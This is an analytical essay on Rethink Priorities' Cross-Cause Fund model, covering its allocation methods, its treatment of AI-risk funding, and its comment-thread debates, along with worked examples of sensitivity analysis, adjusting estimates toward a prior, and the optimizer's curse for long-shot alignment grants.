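Some commenters thought the model gave too much credence to the far future. Vasco Grilo argued that if the team was willing to model effects after 500 years, it should also model how campaigns for farmed animals affect ants and termites in the soil, since both are extremely uncertain. Nick Laing, another forum user, agreed about the uncertainty but would have modelled neither.

Laura Duffy, who worked on the model, replied that researchers already have frameworks for the long-run value of preventing a catastrophe. She added that people agree the end of civilisation would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. Users who doubt there are any effects after a century can set the weights for that period to zero.

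Her distinction holds for preventing extinction, but it is less convincing for the AI fund, because agreeing that extinction is bad doesn't settle whether a particular grant makes it less likely. By the model's own figures, the chances that a grant lowers or raises that risk are almost even when weighted by value.

Duffy also listed weaknesses in the long-run estimates. They largely assume a time of perils, but the risk might instead stay constant or rise again later. She thought the model should perhaps discount effects more heavily the further away they are, since year one million is much more uncertain than year 501. For the AI fund, a different risk path would mostly scale the gains and losses together, so it might not change whether the estimated net effect is positive or negative.

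### From scores to shares

After scoring the funds, the model allocates the budget in steps. Each step goes to the highest-scoring fund, whose score then falls along a diminishing-returns curve. The steps are $10 million in the worked example and $2 million in the Cross-Cause Fund's own calculation, which assumes a budget of $200 million. Under the first worldview, the biosecurity fund gets all of a $10 million budget. With a $100 million budget, it gets $60 million and the nuclear fund gets $40 million.

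The AI fund gets nothing, because the other two funds' scores would first have to fall to about a tenth of their starting values. It gets nothing in the page's other scenarios either. Rethink Priorities' FAQ explains why AI risk doesn't receive the whole fund by citing the low odds of success, the urgency of present suffering and aversion to risk. A simpler reason is that, on the March figures, even a risk-neutral donor who counts the far future would fund biosecurity first.

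The model applies diminishing returns to a fund's whole score, so gains and losses shrink in the same proportion. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the model doesn't distinguish a project that becomes less likely to succeed from one that becomes more likely to backfire. This matters little for most funds, but it could hide a change of sign in the AI fund's neutral score. If the fund's later grants did 5% less good than the first ones and just as much harm, the true score would be negative, but the model would show it as only slightly lower.

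The remaining step is to combine worldviews that disagree. Suppose a donor with $10 million to give has 20% credence in the risk-neutral worldview and 80% in an otherwise identical upside-sceptical one. Biosecurity ranks highest under the risk-neutral worldview, and GiveWell's fund ranks highest under the upside-sceptical one.

One method divides the money in proportion to credence, so the biosecurity fund gets $2 million and GiveWell's gets $8 million. Another method, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", averages each fund's scores across the worldviews and gives the money to the fund with the highest average. The biosecurity fund's average is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10³¹ − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10²⁹, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰, and GiveWell's is about 19,800. The biosecurity fund therefore gets all $10 million, even though the donor thinks the worldview that favours it is probably wrong.

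Rethink Priorities says that the 80% credence makes no practical difference here. That is true at 80%, but upside scepticism gives biosecurity a very large negative score. If the donor's credence in the neutral worldview fell below about 4.4%, biosecurity's average score would turn negative and GiveWell's fund would get everything. The AI fund's average is positive only if the donor has at least 96% credence in the neutral worldview, so for a donor with even 5% credence in upside scepticism, this method rates giving to the AI fund as worse than not spending the money.

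Dividing the budget by credence avoids such takeovers, but it ignores how much is at stake. Two equally credible worldviews control equal shares of the budget, even if the funds are almost equally good under one and the choice is between a great benefit and a disaster under the other. Rethink Priorities doesn't fully trust any method, so it also gives each one a credence and averages their allocations, weighted by those credences. It advises against giving any method more than 50%. If a donor gave expected choiceworthiness 10% and division by credence 90%, the biosecurity fund in the example would get $2.8 million.

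The real calculation also includes bargaining methods, which treat the worldviews as parties negotiating over a shared budget. Nash bargaining, the best-known of these, chooses the split that maximises the product of the parties' gains compared with having no agreement. Rethink Priorities favours this approach because bigger numbers alone can't give one worldview control of the budget.

### The AI discount and later changes

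At launch, the model cut the scores of all the other funds by 40%, including those for biosecurity and nuclear weapons, because an AI catastrophe or rapid technological change could make other charitable work less valuable.

When a commenter asked where the 40% came from, Marcus Davis, the head of Rethink Priorities, said he had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, some of them at AI companies, and combined their answers with his own judgement. He called the result an approximation without a rigorous model behind it, and hoped to replace it with formal surveys.

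Davis also reported that raising the discount to 90% wouldn't send much more money to AI, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks. Under a worldview that scores the AI fund below zero, no discount on the other funds can help it, because multiplying their scores by a positive number never makes a harmful fund the best choice. Davis gave a similar explanation, saying that a donor needs a certain attitude to risk to fund long shots at all. The discount would matter more under the risk-neutral worldview in the worked example, which has no AI discount. There, a 90% discount would lower the biosecurity fund's score to 1.12 × 10³⁰, almost exactly the AI fund's 1.10 × 10³⁰, and the AI fund would receive a substantial part of any large budget.

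Rethink Priorities has changed several parts of the model since then. The table compares the launch version with the methodology page as it stood in December 2026.

| Part of the model | May 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for combining worldviews | Nine | Six |
| Effect of AI on other work | One discount for all funds except AI | A separate multiplier for each fund |
| Distant effects | One discount factor per period | One factor for effects that fade, another for doubt about whether they are good or bad |
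| Animals | One moral weight per species | A probability that the species matters morally, and a weight if it does |
| Common unit | A year of human life | A year lived with a disability |

The separate multipliers address a point Davis conceded at launch, that AI may affect biosecurity differently from other causes. They can be above 1, for example when AI would speed up a fund's research. The new factor for doubt is more relevant to AI safety. Users can now set aside a period in a worldview because nobody knows whether the effects in it are good or bad, separately from caring less about people who live later. But the factor applies to a whole period for every fund, so a user can't express doubt about the AI fund's long-run effects while trusting those of the biosecurity fund.

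Donors who disagree with the defaults can use Donor Compass, a public version of the model. A four-question quiz returns a recommended split, and an advanced mode lets users enter several worldviews and choose how to combine them. Rethink Priorities' *Donor Compass* recommends that most donors keep the organisation's own allocation. The quiz question on AI asks how much priority reducing existential risk from AI should get over other causes, from 0% to 100%, where 0% means no adjustment rather than no money for AI. One early user found this question baffling and couldn't tell what 20% or 50% would mean.

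### The first $700,000

According to commenters, 46% of the money in the 18 May split went to animal welfare, about 2.5 times as much as to human welfare. That implies about 18% for global health and about 36% for the three catastrophic-risk funds together. One commenter objected to spending a third of the fund on AI risk, but that figure almost certainly covers biosecurity and nuclear weapons too.

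The AI fund's share is one of the least certain parts of the result. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, which gives the current split, says that the division among the catastrophic-risk funds deserves less confidence than the rest because it depends on each area's share of existential risk. According to the methodology page, small changes in these shares can move significant amounts of money.

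Webster reports in the newsletter article *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000 according to the recommended split. If the proportions had not changed since May, about $250,000 of this went to the three catastrophic-risk funds.

The round was smaller than one of the model's $2 million steps, yet it followed a split designed for $200 million. Rethink Priorities defends this by describing each gift as part of a "megadonor" that takes diminishing returns into account. The argument works if the other $199 million arrives. Until then, some of the money goes to funds that should receive it, according to the model, only after the best ones have received tens of millions. In the worked example, all of the first $700,000 would go to biosecurity under the risk-neutral worldview, but 40% of it goes to nuclear weapons policy under the $100 million split. The loss is tiny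 because the two scores are nearly equal, but it could be larger for funds whose scores differ more.

Conversely, some funds' recommended allocation could be several times their current budget, more than they could spend well within a few months. Rethink Priorities aims to pass on money within eight weeks when a fund has strong opportunities, and otherwise holds some of it back.

### Who chose the inputs

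Two days after the launch, Laing said his biggest concern was the research team's backgrounds. He had asked the AI system Claude to rank the researchers' interests based on their earlier work. By his account, half had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none had a special interest in global health. He admired the work, but thought that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions needed a team with more varied starting views, especially now that it was being used to direct donations.

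Davis replied that he didn't consider any organisation in effective altruism unbiased on this question, including his own, which published its assumptions for that reason. He said that the people on Laing's list weren't the main contributors, and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. He had also heard people in each of the three cause areas complain that the team was too friendly to the others. Laing had taken his list from a team page that the fund's website linked to, so his mistake was understandable. Rethink Priorities now says that the project team comes mostly from two of its research groups, including the one on that page.

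Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from Longview, which runs both the AI fund and the nuclear fund, and from the organisations behind the three animal funds. It says it has no role in their grantmaking and evaluates them independently.

Davis asked critics to identify specific inputs that were wrong, and Grilo later did this for cage-free campaigns. In the discussion of the first distribution, he asked how Rethink Priorities got its range of 3.6 to 22 hens helped per dollar. Duffy explained that she had combined two estimates for one charity. One was an outside evaluator's range of 2 to 44 hens per dollar. The other was based on the charity's own figure of 2. She multiplied that figure by 6 to 15 to account for faster progress, then cut the result by 70% because the next dollar probably helps fewer hens than the average past dollar. She called the 70% a rough guess.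 While checking, she found that the upper end of the range should have been 29, and corrected it.

The exchange supports Davis's case for publishing the inputs, since an outsider's question exposed an error within weeks of the money going out. The error could be shown because someone had counted the hens. A critic who doubts the AI fund's inputs has no such count and can only offer a different guess, so it matters more whose guess the model uses. Laing noted, relatedly, that people still argue about whether work on AI risk has done good or harm so far.

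## Which guessed inputs decide the result?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. A critic can use it to find out whether a guessed input matters, even without data to check the guess against. For a model that only multiplies and divides positive numbers, the analysis takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### A model with three guesses

Suppose a funder considering an alignment project has made three guesses, leaving out backfire for now. Each guess is a 90% interval, a range that the funder is 90% sure contains the true value. All the figures are invented.

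| Input | 90% interval | Factor between the ends | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $30 million–$300 million | 10 | 7% |
| Chance of any effect | 0.1%–10% | 100 | 29% |
| Size of the effect | 0.1–100 basis points | 1,000 | 64% |

If the inputs are independent and each has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, then their product is also lognormal, and its log variance is the sum of theirs (from the lecture *Fault Tree Uncertainties*). This is because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and the variances of independent quantities add. The log variances also add when one input is divided by another.

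A bell curve's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the logarithm of the cost has a standard deviation of ln 10 ÷ 3.29, or 0.70, and a variance of 0.49. The variance is 1.96 for the chance of an effect and 4.41 for its size, which brings the total to 6.86. The shares in the table follow from these figures. Variance grows with the square of the interval's width, so an input uncertain by three orders of magnitude contributes nine times as much as an input uncertain by one.

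*Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo*, a forum post, gives a shortcut for the range of the result:

*range of result = e^√[(ln range₁)² + (ln range₂)² + (ln range₃)²]*

The result's range, meaning the ratio of the top of its 90% interval to the bottom, is about 5,500. According to the post, it is a mistake to calculate this range by multiplying all the pessimistic values together and then all the optimistic ones. That would give a range of a million, but the chance that all three inputs land in their best 5% at once is 1 in 8,000.

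The shortcut also works on a published model. Sempere's estimate of what the technical AI safety field has achieved per dollar has four inputs, with ranges of about 2.1 (salaries), 2.3 (career length), 33 (size of the field) and 200 (risk removed). The formula predicts a range of about 640 for the result, close to the 700 he reported. The guess about risk removed accounts for 67% of the variance and the size of the field for 30%. Salaries and career length together account for 3%, so a careful salary survey would barely have narrowed the result.

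### Mean or median

In the invented example, the median result is a third of a basis point per billion dollars, or $3 billion per basis point. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e^(variance ÷ 2), and that factor is 31 here, so the mean result is about 10 basis points per billion dollars, or $97 million per basis point. Both figures come from the same three guesses, but Linch would have been comfortable with a project at $97 million per basis point and would have leaned against one at $3 billion.

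A funder who wants to maximise expected value should use the mean. But about 90% of simulated draws fall below it, and the top 1% account for about 60% of it. The mean therefore depends mostly on what the funder believes about the extreme upper tail, where evidence is weakest.

The upper bound of the widest input, the size of the effect, matters most. Raising it from 100 to 200 basis points multiplies the mean by 2.25, and raising it to 1,000 multiplies the mean by 18. Doubling the lower bound from 0.1 to 0.2 basis points makes the project look better in the bad cases but reduces the mean by about 7%, because a narrower interval with the same upper bound implies a thinner upper tail.

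In some of these draws, the project removes more risk than exists. If the baseline risk is 10%, no project can remove more than 1,000 basis points. About 0.3% of draws exceed that limit, and they account for 26% of the mean. Capping them at 1,000 cuts the mean by about 15%. If the baseline risk is 1%, the cap is 100 basis points and cuts the mean by half.

Two people who agree on a 90% interval can get very different means if they choose distributions of different shapes. If all of Sempere's inputs were lognormal, his mean cost per basis point would be about seven times the median. It was about 3,500 times the median, so at least one of his distributions must allow far more extreme values, probably by letting the risk removed come much closer to zero. When Rethink Priorities released the CCM, it warned that someone who knows nothing about a quantity has no good way to decide where its distribution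 should end, and that choosing an endpoint can give false confidence that the model accounts for their ignorance.

The choice between mean and median matters much less for well-studied projects. Laura Duffy explained in the discussion of Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* that she had turned an outside estimate of 2 to 44 hens helped per dollar into a lognormal with a mean of 14. The evaluator's best guess was 11, and Duffy wasn't sure whether that was a mean or a median. The median of her distribution is about 9, so confusing the two could change that estimate by about half, whereas it would change the result thirtyfold in the alignment example.

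### What better evidence would change

The table shows how much uncertainty would remain if the funder learned that one input was exactly equal to its median.

| Input learned exactly | Remaining range of the result | Mean price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,500 | $97 million |
| Cost | 4,000 | $124 million |
| Chance of any effect | 1,450 | $259 million |
| Size of the effect | 170 | $881 million |

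Knowing the cost would barely narrow the range of results. Even if both the cost and the chance of an effect were known, the result would still span a factor of 1,000. Narrowing the range for the size of the effect from three orders of magnitude to one and a half, with the other two inputs no better known, would leave the result spanning a factor of about 490. Researchers usually find costs easier to study than effects on existential risk, so they can add a lot of detail to a model without making its result much more certain.

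The price rises in each row because fixing an input at its median also removes part of the upper tail. The input could also turn out to be above its median, and the expected reduction per dollar stays the same when averaged over everything the funder might learn, so the higher prices aren't a reason to avoid research.

A funder can also ask how much knowing an input would improve their decision. Suppose the alternative is a project that reliably costs $500 million per basis point of risk reduction. Learning the alignment project's cost before choosing would raise the expected reduction in risk by only about 0.1%, because it would hardly ever change the choice. Learning the chance that the project has an effect would raise it by 3%, and learning the size of that effect would raise it by 8%.

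### Testing inputs in larger models

Most models aren't simple products, so modellers need methods that work for any formula. They usually use a one-at-a-time test. The modeller sets every input to its central value, moves one from the bottom of its range to the top, records how much the result changes, and repeats this for the others. In the example, the result would change by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000, which ranks the inputs correctly.

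Tests that vary one input at a time miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Duffy described one in the CCF model. Giving even a small weight to effects more than 500 years away usually makes the catastrophic-risk funds look far better. But the same change might instead lead a very risk-averse donor to avoid some of those funds, because the possible harm would also last much longer.

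Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, take account of interactions by varying all the inputs together. Each input gets two:

*first-order index = variance of the average result at each value of the input ÷ total variance*

*total index = average variance left when all other inputs are known ÷ total variance*

An input's first-order index is the share of the variance in the result that it explains by itself. Its total index also includes the share from its interactions with other inputs. If the total index is much larger, the input matters mainly in combination with others.

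In the example, the two indices are equal for the logarithm of the result (the 7%, 29% and 64% above) but very different for the result itself.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.1% | 39% |
| Chance of any effect | 0.6% | 86% |
| Size of the effect | 8.5% | 99% |

The first-order indices add up to only 9%. The other 91% of the variance comes from combinations of inputs, such as a large effect in a draw where the project is also cheap and likely to work. The CCM has the same pattern, and some of its most valuable results were too extreme to fit on the charts. A reader who saw only the first-order indices of the result might conclude that the chance of an effect hardly matters, so a modeller should say whether a published index refers to the result or to its logarithm.

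### Changes of sign and linked inputs

Adding log variances doesn't work if a project can do harm, because negative numbers have no logarithm. It also fails for a benefit minus a harm even when both are lognormal, because a sum or difference of lognormals isn't lognormal.

Variance is also a poor guide to what a funder needs to know in this case. Suppose the chance that an effect is good is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and that a harm would be as large as a benefit. The bracket in the formula then ranges from −0.2 to +0.6, and the project does more harm than good in a quarter of cases. If the funder's only alternative is to do nothing, learning this input first would raise the expected benefit by 12.5%, because the funder could decline in those cases. Learning the size of the effect, which adds far more variance, would not raise the expected benefit at all, because the size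 never changes whether the project is better than doing nothing.

Inputs that move together cause a different problem. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their combined logarithm gains an extra term:

*total variance = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂*

In the example, the chance of an effect and the size of that effect might be positively correlated, because both would be higher if alignment is fairly easy. They might instead be negatively correlated if the projects most likely to achieve something are modest.

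| Correlation between chance and size | Range of the result | Mean price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 30,000 | $22 million |
| 0 | 5,500 | $97 million |
| −0.5 | 670 | $423 million |

The price changes by a factor of 19 although every interval stays the same. Correlation also makes Sobol indices hard to interpret, because the variance can be divided between two correlated inputs in more than one way. Modellers can run the model under several plausible correlations and report all the results. Doing so matters most when an input is linked to the value of the future, as backfire may be through a link with fast expansion into space. Rethink Priorities gives another example. If a high moral weight for shrimp made digital minds seem more likely, and so larger populations around each star, the comparison between shrimp welfare and AI risk could look quite different.

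Software can also remove a correlation by accident. *FOLK WISDOM*, a programmer's notes on estimation tools, discusses a short script that defines *a* as 1 to 10, *b* as twice *a*, and *c* as *b* divided by *a*. The answer should be exactly 2, but if the tool draws a new value for *a* each time the name appears, *c* ranges from about 0.4 to 10. *FOLK WISDOM* reports the same ambiguity in squigglepy, the code library Rethink Priorities used to build much of the CCM.

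### Sampling or calculating

Sampling is an inefficient way to find the mean of a very skewed distribution. In the three-input example, the typical error is about as large as the mean itself with 1,000 draws, and still 8% of the mean with 150,000. Small samples usually underestimate the mean because they tend to miss the rare draws that account for most of it. The exact formula has no sampling error. Sampling noise was much worse in the CCM because averting an extinction is a far rarer event.

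Simulated sums of lognormals have the same problem. *SoLN paper supporting materials*, a page from the makers of the modelling program Analytica, notes that the percentiles of these sums are often inaccurate even with very large samples, especially in the tails.

Numerical integration lies between sampling and an exact formula. A program might cut each input's distribution into 200 slices and record each slice's probability and average value. To multiply two inputs, it multiplies every slice of one by every slice of the other, then groups the 40,000 products back into 200 slices. The extreme slices always count, weighted by their small probability, whereas a sample may contain no values from them.

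Michael Dickens tried both alternatives, exact simplifications and numerical methods, after the CCM's release. He wrote in the discussion of the launch post that the simplifications had been "pretty easy". Numerical methods were much harder, because code that accepts any distribution has to handle many special cases. His code passed a wide variety of tests, but much of the CCM's code assumes a distribution is a list of random samples, so switching the model over would have taken a long time. The team didn't have the capacity to do numerical integration well while it was building the tool.

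As Derek Shiller argued, sampling is more flexible, which makes it a good starting method for a team that expects to keep adding features. But sampling worked worst for the rare successes and backfires, where the CCM most needed precision. By the time of that discussion, the team was already adding more direct calculations where it could.

*Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo* describes a compromise in which the modeller averages each independent input separately, by simulation if necessary, and then multiplies the averages. For benefit per dollar, the modeller has to average *one divided by the cost*. Dividing by the average cost instead would understate the result by almost 40% in the example.

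### The missing analysis of the CCF model

When Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund on 20 May 2026, Duffy wrote that the team would soon release a detailed sensitivity analysis. The Rethink Priorities FAQ also lists one as coming soon. The methodology page describes a more advanced analysis, also under way, of how the recommendations respond to changes in the input distributions. Neither page gives any results, including which inputs matter most to the AI fund.

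The nearest substitute is the worked example that Rethink Priorities published with the March data, which changes a few settings in turn.

| Scenario | Recommended split |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, humans only, $10 million | Biosecurity 100% |
| Same, but sceptical of extreme gains | GiveWell 100% |
| Same as the first, but $100 million | Biosecurity 60%, nuclear 40% |
| $100 million, 70% credence in the neutral view and 30% in the sceptical one | Biosecurity 40%, nuclear 30%, GiveWell 30% |
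| $100 million, with 40% credence in a view that values animals | Animals 40%, biosecurity 27%, nuclear 18%, GiveWell 15% |

Switching from the neutral to the sceptical profile lowers the score of GiveWell's fund by 1% and the score of the other global health fund, which works on lead exposure, by 9%. The same switch makes all three catastrophic-risk scores negative. The last two rows divide the budget by credence, so the credences largely determine the split between causes, and the cost-effectiveness estimates mainly determine which fund is chosen under each view.

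None of these scenarios changes a fund's estimated effectiveness, and the AI fund receives nothing in any of them. So the example can't show how much more effective the AI fund would have to be to receive money, or whether a small change in its inputs would be enough. Marcus Davis's test of a larger AI discount can't show this either, because it changed how the model treats the other funds.

A full analysis would also need ranges for inputs that the model treats as fixed. According to the FAQ, most inputs are single values instead of distributions, though the team simulates each fund's effects. A Sobol analysis would assign zero influence to a fixed moral weight, however contestable, because an input that never varies adds no variance to the result. Rethink Priorities would first have to specify its uncertainty about each weight and credence.

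In the discussion of *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, Davis argued that bias is harder to introduce when researchers can't tell how changing an input would affect the result. That may limit deliberate bias, but it also means neither the team nor its critics know which inputs most deserve scrutiny.

### Three decisions, three rankings

The most influential input depends on what the funder is choosing between. The ranking below is based partly on the ranges in the models described so far and partly on judgement.

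| Decision | Inputs that matter most, in order | Inputs that mostly cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment or another cause | Value of the future; attitude to risk; moral weight of animals; balance of benefit and harm | None |
| Alignment or other existential-risk work | Balance of benefit and harm; AI's share of total risk; share of that risk a dollar removes | Value of the future; moral weight of animals |
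| One alignment project or another | Balance of benefit and harm; chance of any effect; whether someone else would pay; cost | Value of the future; level of AI risk; much of the difficulty of alignment |

In comparisons between causes, the value of the future has by far the widest range of any guessed input. It varied by a factor of about 110 million across Muñoz Morán's 20 cases. If an input that varied by a factor of 100 million were added to the three-input example, it would account for 82% of the variance, and the share due to the size of the effect would fall from 64% to 12%. Rethink Priorities found that the time until extinction and the speed of expansion affected the value of the future most, and that the value of individual lives made little difference. In a later FAQ, it rates moral weights for animals, attitudes to risk and doubts about long-run effects as at least as important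 as cost-effectiveness.

The sign of the future's value is uncertain too. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that people may be largely or completely ignorant of whether the long-term future will be good on balance. A strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities. A range of only positive values, however wide, leaves out the possibility that the future will be bad on balance.

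But an input can account for most of the variance without affecting the decision. A donor can test for this by entering the least favourable value. For example, at the CCM's implied price, alignment research still beats bed nets when only people alive now count. In *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney similarly leans towards empirical assumptions that are unfavourable to work on the far future and asks whether the case for it survives. He sets moral objections aside, so his test covers only the factual inputs. This kind of test suits inputs whose ranges people can't agree on, because it needs only a value that most people would accept as pessimistic.

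The value of the future largely cancels when a funder compares two ways of reducing existential risk, since both results are multiplied by it. Suppose each project's effect is uncertain by a factor of 100, and the value of the future by a factor of 100 million. If the model uses the same value of the future for both projects in each random draw, the ratio of their results spans a factor of about 670. If it draws a separate value for each project, the ratio spans a factor of about 460 billion, which is too wide for the funder to learn anything from the comparison.

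The value of the far future doesn't cancel out completely when a funder compares projects. Some projects also prevent smaller disasters, which matter even if the future is short. The futures that projects protect may also differ in value, because preventing a pandemic may leave humanity facing the danger from AI, while successful alignment might end the "time of perils", the current period of high existential risk. Apart from these cases, the funder can ignore the far future and focus on how much risk comes from AI, what share of it a dollar removes, and whether the work helps at all. In the March data for the CCF model, the AI fund's gains and losses were so close that the funder has to start by asking whether the work helps on balance.

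When a grantmaker is choosing between two alignment projects, the level of AI risk cancels as well. Much of the uncertainty about the size of the effect may cancel too, because it comes from not knowing how hard alignment is, which affects both projects. If all of that uncertainty cancelled in the three-input example, the cost would account for 20% of the remaining variance instead of 7%, and the chance of an effect would account for the other 80%. Facts that the grantmaker can check become more important. For example, a grant adds almost nothing if another funder is certain to pay for the project anyway, and a phone call may be enough to find out whether one is.

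## Should a funder of long-shot research act on these estimates?

In an invented example, a funder can pay $50 million for a programme of theoretical alignment research. The programme has a 0.1% chance of finding a complete solution, which would halve a 10% existential risk, and otherwise it achieves nothing. Halving the risk removes 500 basis points, so the programme removes half a basis point in expectation, at $100 million per basis point. Linch was comfortable with that price. If the true chance is 0.01%, the price is $1 billion per basis point, and Linch would have leaned against the project.

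No available evidence can distinguish a 0.1% chance that a programme succeeds from a 0.01% chance. Even if the funder spent $50 billion on 1,000 such programmes and every one failed, the result would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. All 1,000 would fail 37% of the time if the chance is 0.1% and 90% of the time if it is 0.01%, so their failure would shift the odds between the two by a factor of only 2.5. Breaking the chance into steps doesn't help much either. Three steps with a 10% chance each give 0.1%, and three with a 4.6% chance each give 0.01%, but few people can say whether an untried idea has a 10% or a 5% chance of working.

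### The case for using the number

A funder who maximises expected value doesn't need to know which figure is right. If both are equally likely, the chance of success is their average, 0.055%, and a basis point costs about $180 million. But the most optimistic figure largely determines the average, as in the previous section. Adding a third possibility of 1%, with all three equally likely, lowers the cost to $27 million.

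The best-known defence of funding long shots is *Hits-based giving* (2016), which Holden Karnofsky wrote while running Open Philanthropy. He argues that a few enormous successes can make up for many failures, as they do in venture capital. He values a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as much as the certainty of preventing 500. One of his examples is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved more than a billion people from starvation. He also argues that a funder who insists on strong evidence will mostly back ideas that others have already explored, because good evidence takes years and money to produce.

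Karnofsky was defending work that is "more than 90% likely to fail", which is very different from 99.9%. A funder who makes 50 independent grants is almost certain to get at least one success if each has a 10% chance, but the probability falls to about 5% if each has a 0.1% chance. At those lower odds, a funder would need about 690 programmes, costing $35 billion, for an even chance of at least one success. That is 35 years of everything that Coefficient Giving's staff expected to spend on AI in 2026. The expected value is still as high as the formula gives, but the funder can't count on successes to make up for the failures and will probably never see one. A donor with the upside-sceptical risk profile would give the programme no credit.

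The historical examples are also weaker evidence than they look, because people remember the long shots that succeeded and nobody has counted how many failed. Eight months after Karnofsky's essay, Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 for a study of how often such long shots succeed. Karnofsky expected that good grants would often look overconfident and underinformed to outsiders, and accepted that some of them really would be, so an outsider can't easily tell a well-judged long shot from a badly judged one.

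Rethink Priorities makes a more modest case for stating a number. A funder who refuses to write down a probability still has to decide, and the decision implies one. "A small chance" could mean 1% or 0.001%, so two people who agree on the words may disagree by a factor of 1,000. Writing the figure down lets others find the step in the reasoning they think is wrong, and makes it harder to quietly adjust that reasoning until it supports a favourite project.

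This seems right as an argument for stating the 0.1%, but stating the figure doesn't make it more accurate. Rethink Priorities also claims that, for a funder allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending a million dollars on modelling. The arithmetic is wrong, since 0.001% of $500 million is $5,000. To justify its cost, a million-dollar model would have to improve the use of $500 million by 0.2%. That is still a small improvement, and a model might achieve it just by helping the funder avoid a few large mistakes.

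### Adjusting towards a prior

In 2011, five years before he defended long shots, Karnofsky warned against taking rough estimates at face value, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. His simplest example compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. A beer-rating site he cites produces the same ranking by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three perfect reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

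The same method works for charities, and Dickens later used it in his spreadsheet to combine rough estimates with a prior for charitable projects in general. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves, the formula is

*weight on the estimate = variance of the prior ÷ (variance of the prior + variance of the error)*

For projects whose value varies by large factors, the calculation uses logarithms. Suppose the logarithm of projects' true value has a standard deviation of 1, and the error in the estimate has one of 2.6, about the same as the uncertainty in the three-guess example of the previous section. The weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 2.6²), or 0.13. A project that looks 1,000 times better than the typical (median) one is 6.9 above it on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying by the weight gives 0.89, and converting back gives 2.4. The funder should expect the project to be about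 2.4 times better than typical, not 1,000 times. (That is the median. The mean is 3.8.)

If a typical project costs $100 billion per basis point (another invented figure), the theory programme looks 1,000 times better at $100 million, and its adjusted price is about $41 billion. If its chance of success is instead 0.01%, it looks 100 times better, and the adjusted price is about $55 billion. Because the adjusted price comes almost entirely from the prior, the tenfold gap between the two guesses shrinks to a difference of about a third, and the funder has little reason to care which guess is right.

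The adjusted price therefore depends on what counts as a typical project. If the funder compares the programme only with other alignment research, and thinks such research typically costs $1 billion per basis point, the programme looks ten times better and its adjusted price is about $740 million. That is cheaper than bed nets even for someone who counts only people alive now, whereas $41 billion is far more expensive. GiveWell acknowledged this problem, noting that a deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities, and that nobody had the averages for any of these groups. Karnofsky concluded that a funder usually does better to adjust by judgement than by formula.

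He also objected to the common practice of discounting an optimistic estimate by some round number. If the error grows in proportion to the claim, even a 99.99% discount can be too small. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, give or take X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1. A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Toby Ord replied in the comments that a bell curve is the wrong prior for such extreme cases, and that it doesn't quite fit health programmes either, since some do harm and others save more money than they cost.

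The funder also risks adjusting twice. If they arrived at 0.1% by considering how rarely theoretical programmes solve large problems, the estimate already includes the prior, and the full adjustment would be too harsh. The full adjustment is most appropriate for estimates built from a project's own plan without considering how similar plans have turned out.

### Choosing the best of many estimates

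A funder who compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. In one of their examples (quoted in *Optimizer's curse*), three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, which was still the case after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation.

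The effect is very large when estimates are as noisy as those for alignment research. Suppose a funder examines 100 equally good projects, with an error of 2.6 on the logarithmic scale for each. The best-looking one will typically seem about 600 times better than it is, so a funder should expect an apparent advantage of several hundredfold even when the projects don't differ.

The curse also favours proposals with the most uncertain estimates. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 blog post by titotal, simulates a choice among 30 projects whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. Half are "grounded", with an error of 50 lives in their estimates, and half are "speculative", with an error of 200. The speculative projects are no better on average, but one of them has the highest estimate 93% of the time. A funder who ignored the speculative projects would save nearly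 twice as many lives as one who always chose the highest estimate.

Smith and Winkler correct estimates with the same weighted average as Karnofsky. In titotal's simulation, this multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative project must look four times as good as a grounded one to compete. The funder then picks the better of the top grounded and top speculative projects 75% of the time, up from about 30%. Where every estimate is equally noisy and the prior is the same, the adjustment doesn't change the ranking. A grantmaker choosing among equally speculative theory programmes should still take the one that looks best, but expect much less from it than estimated.

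When a funder compares alignment projects, errors shared by their cost-effectiveness estimates, such as an overestimate of AI risk, cancel out. This weakens the optimizer's curse, so a correction that treats all errors as independent would be too strong.

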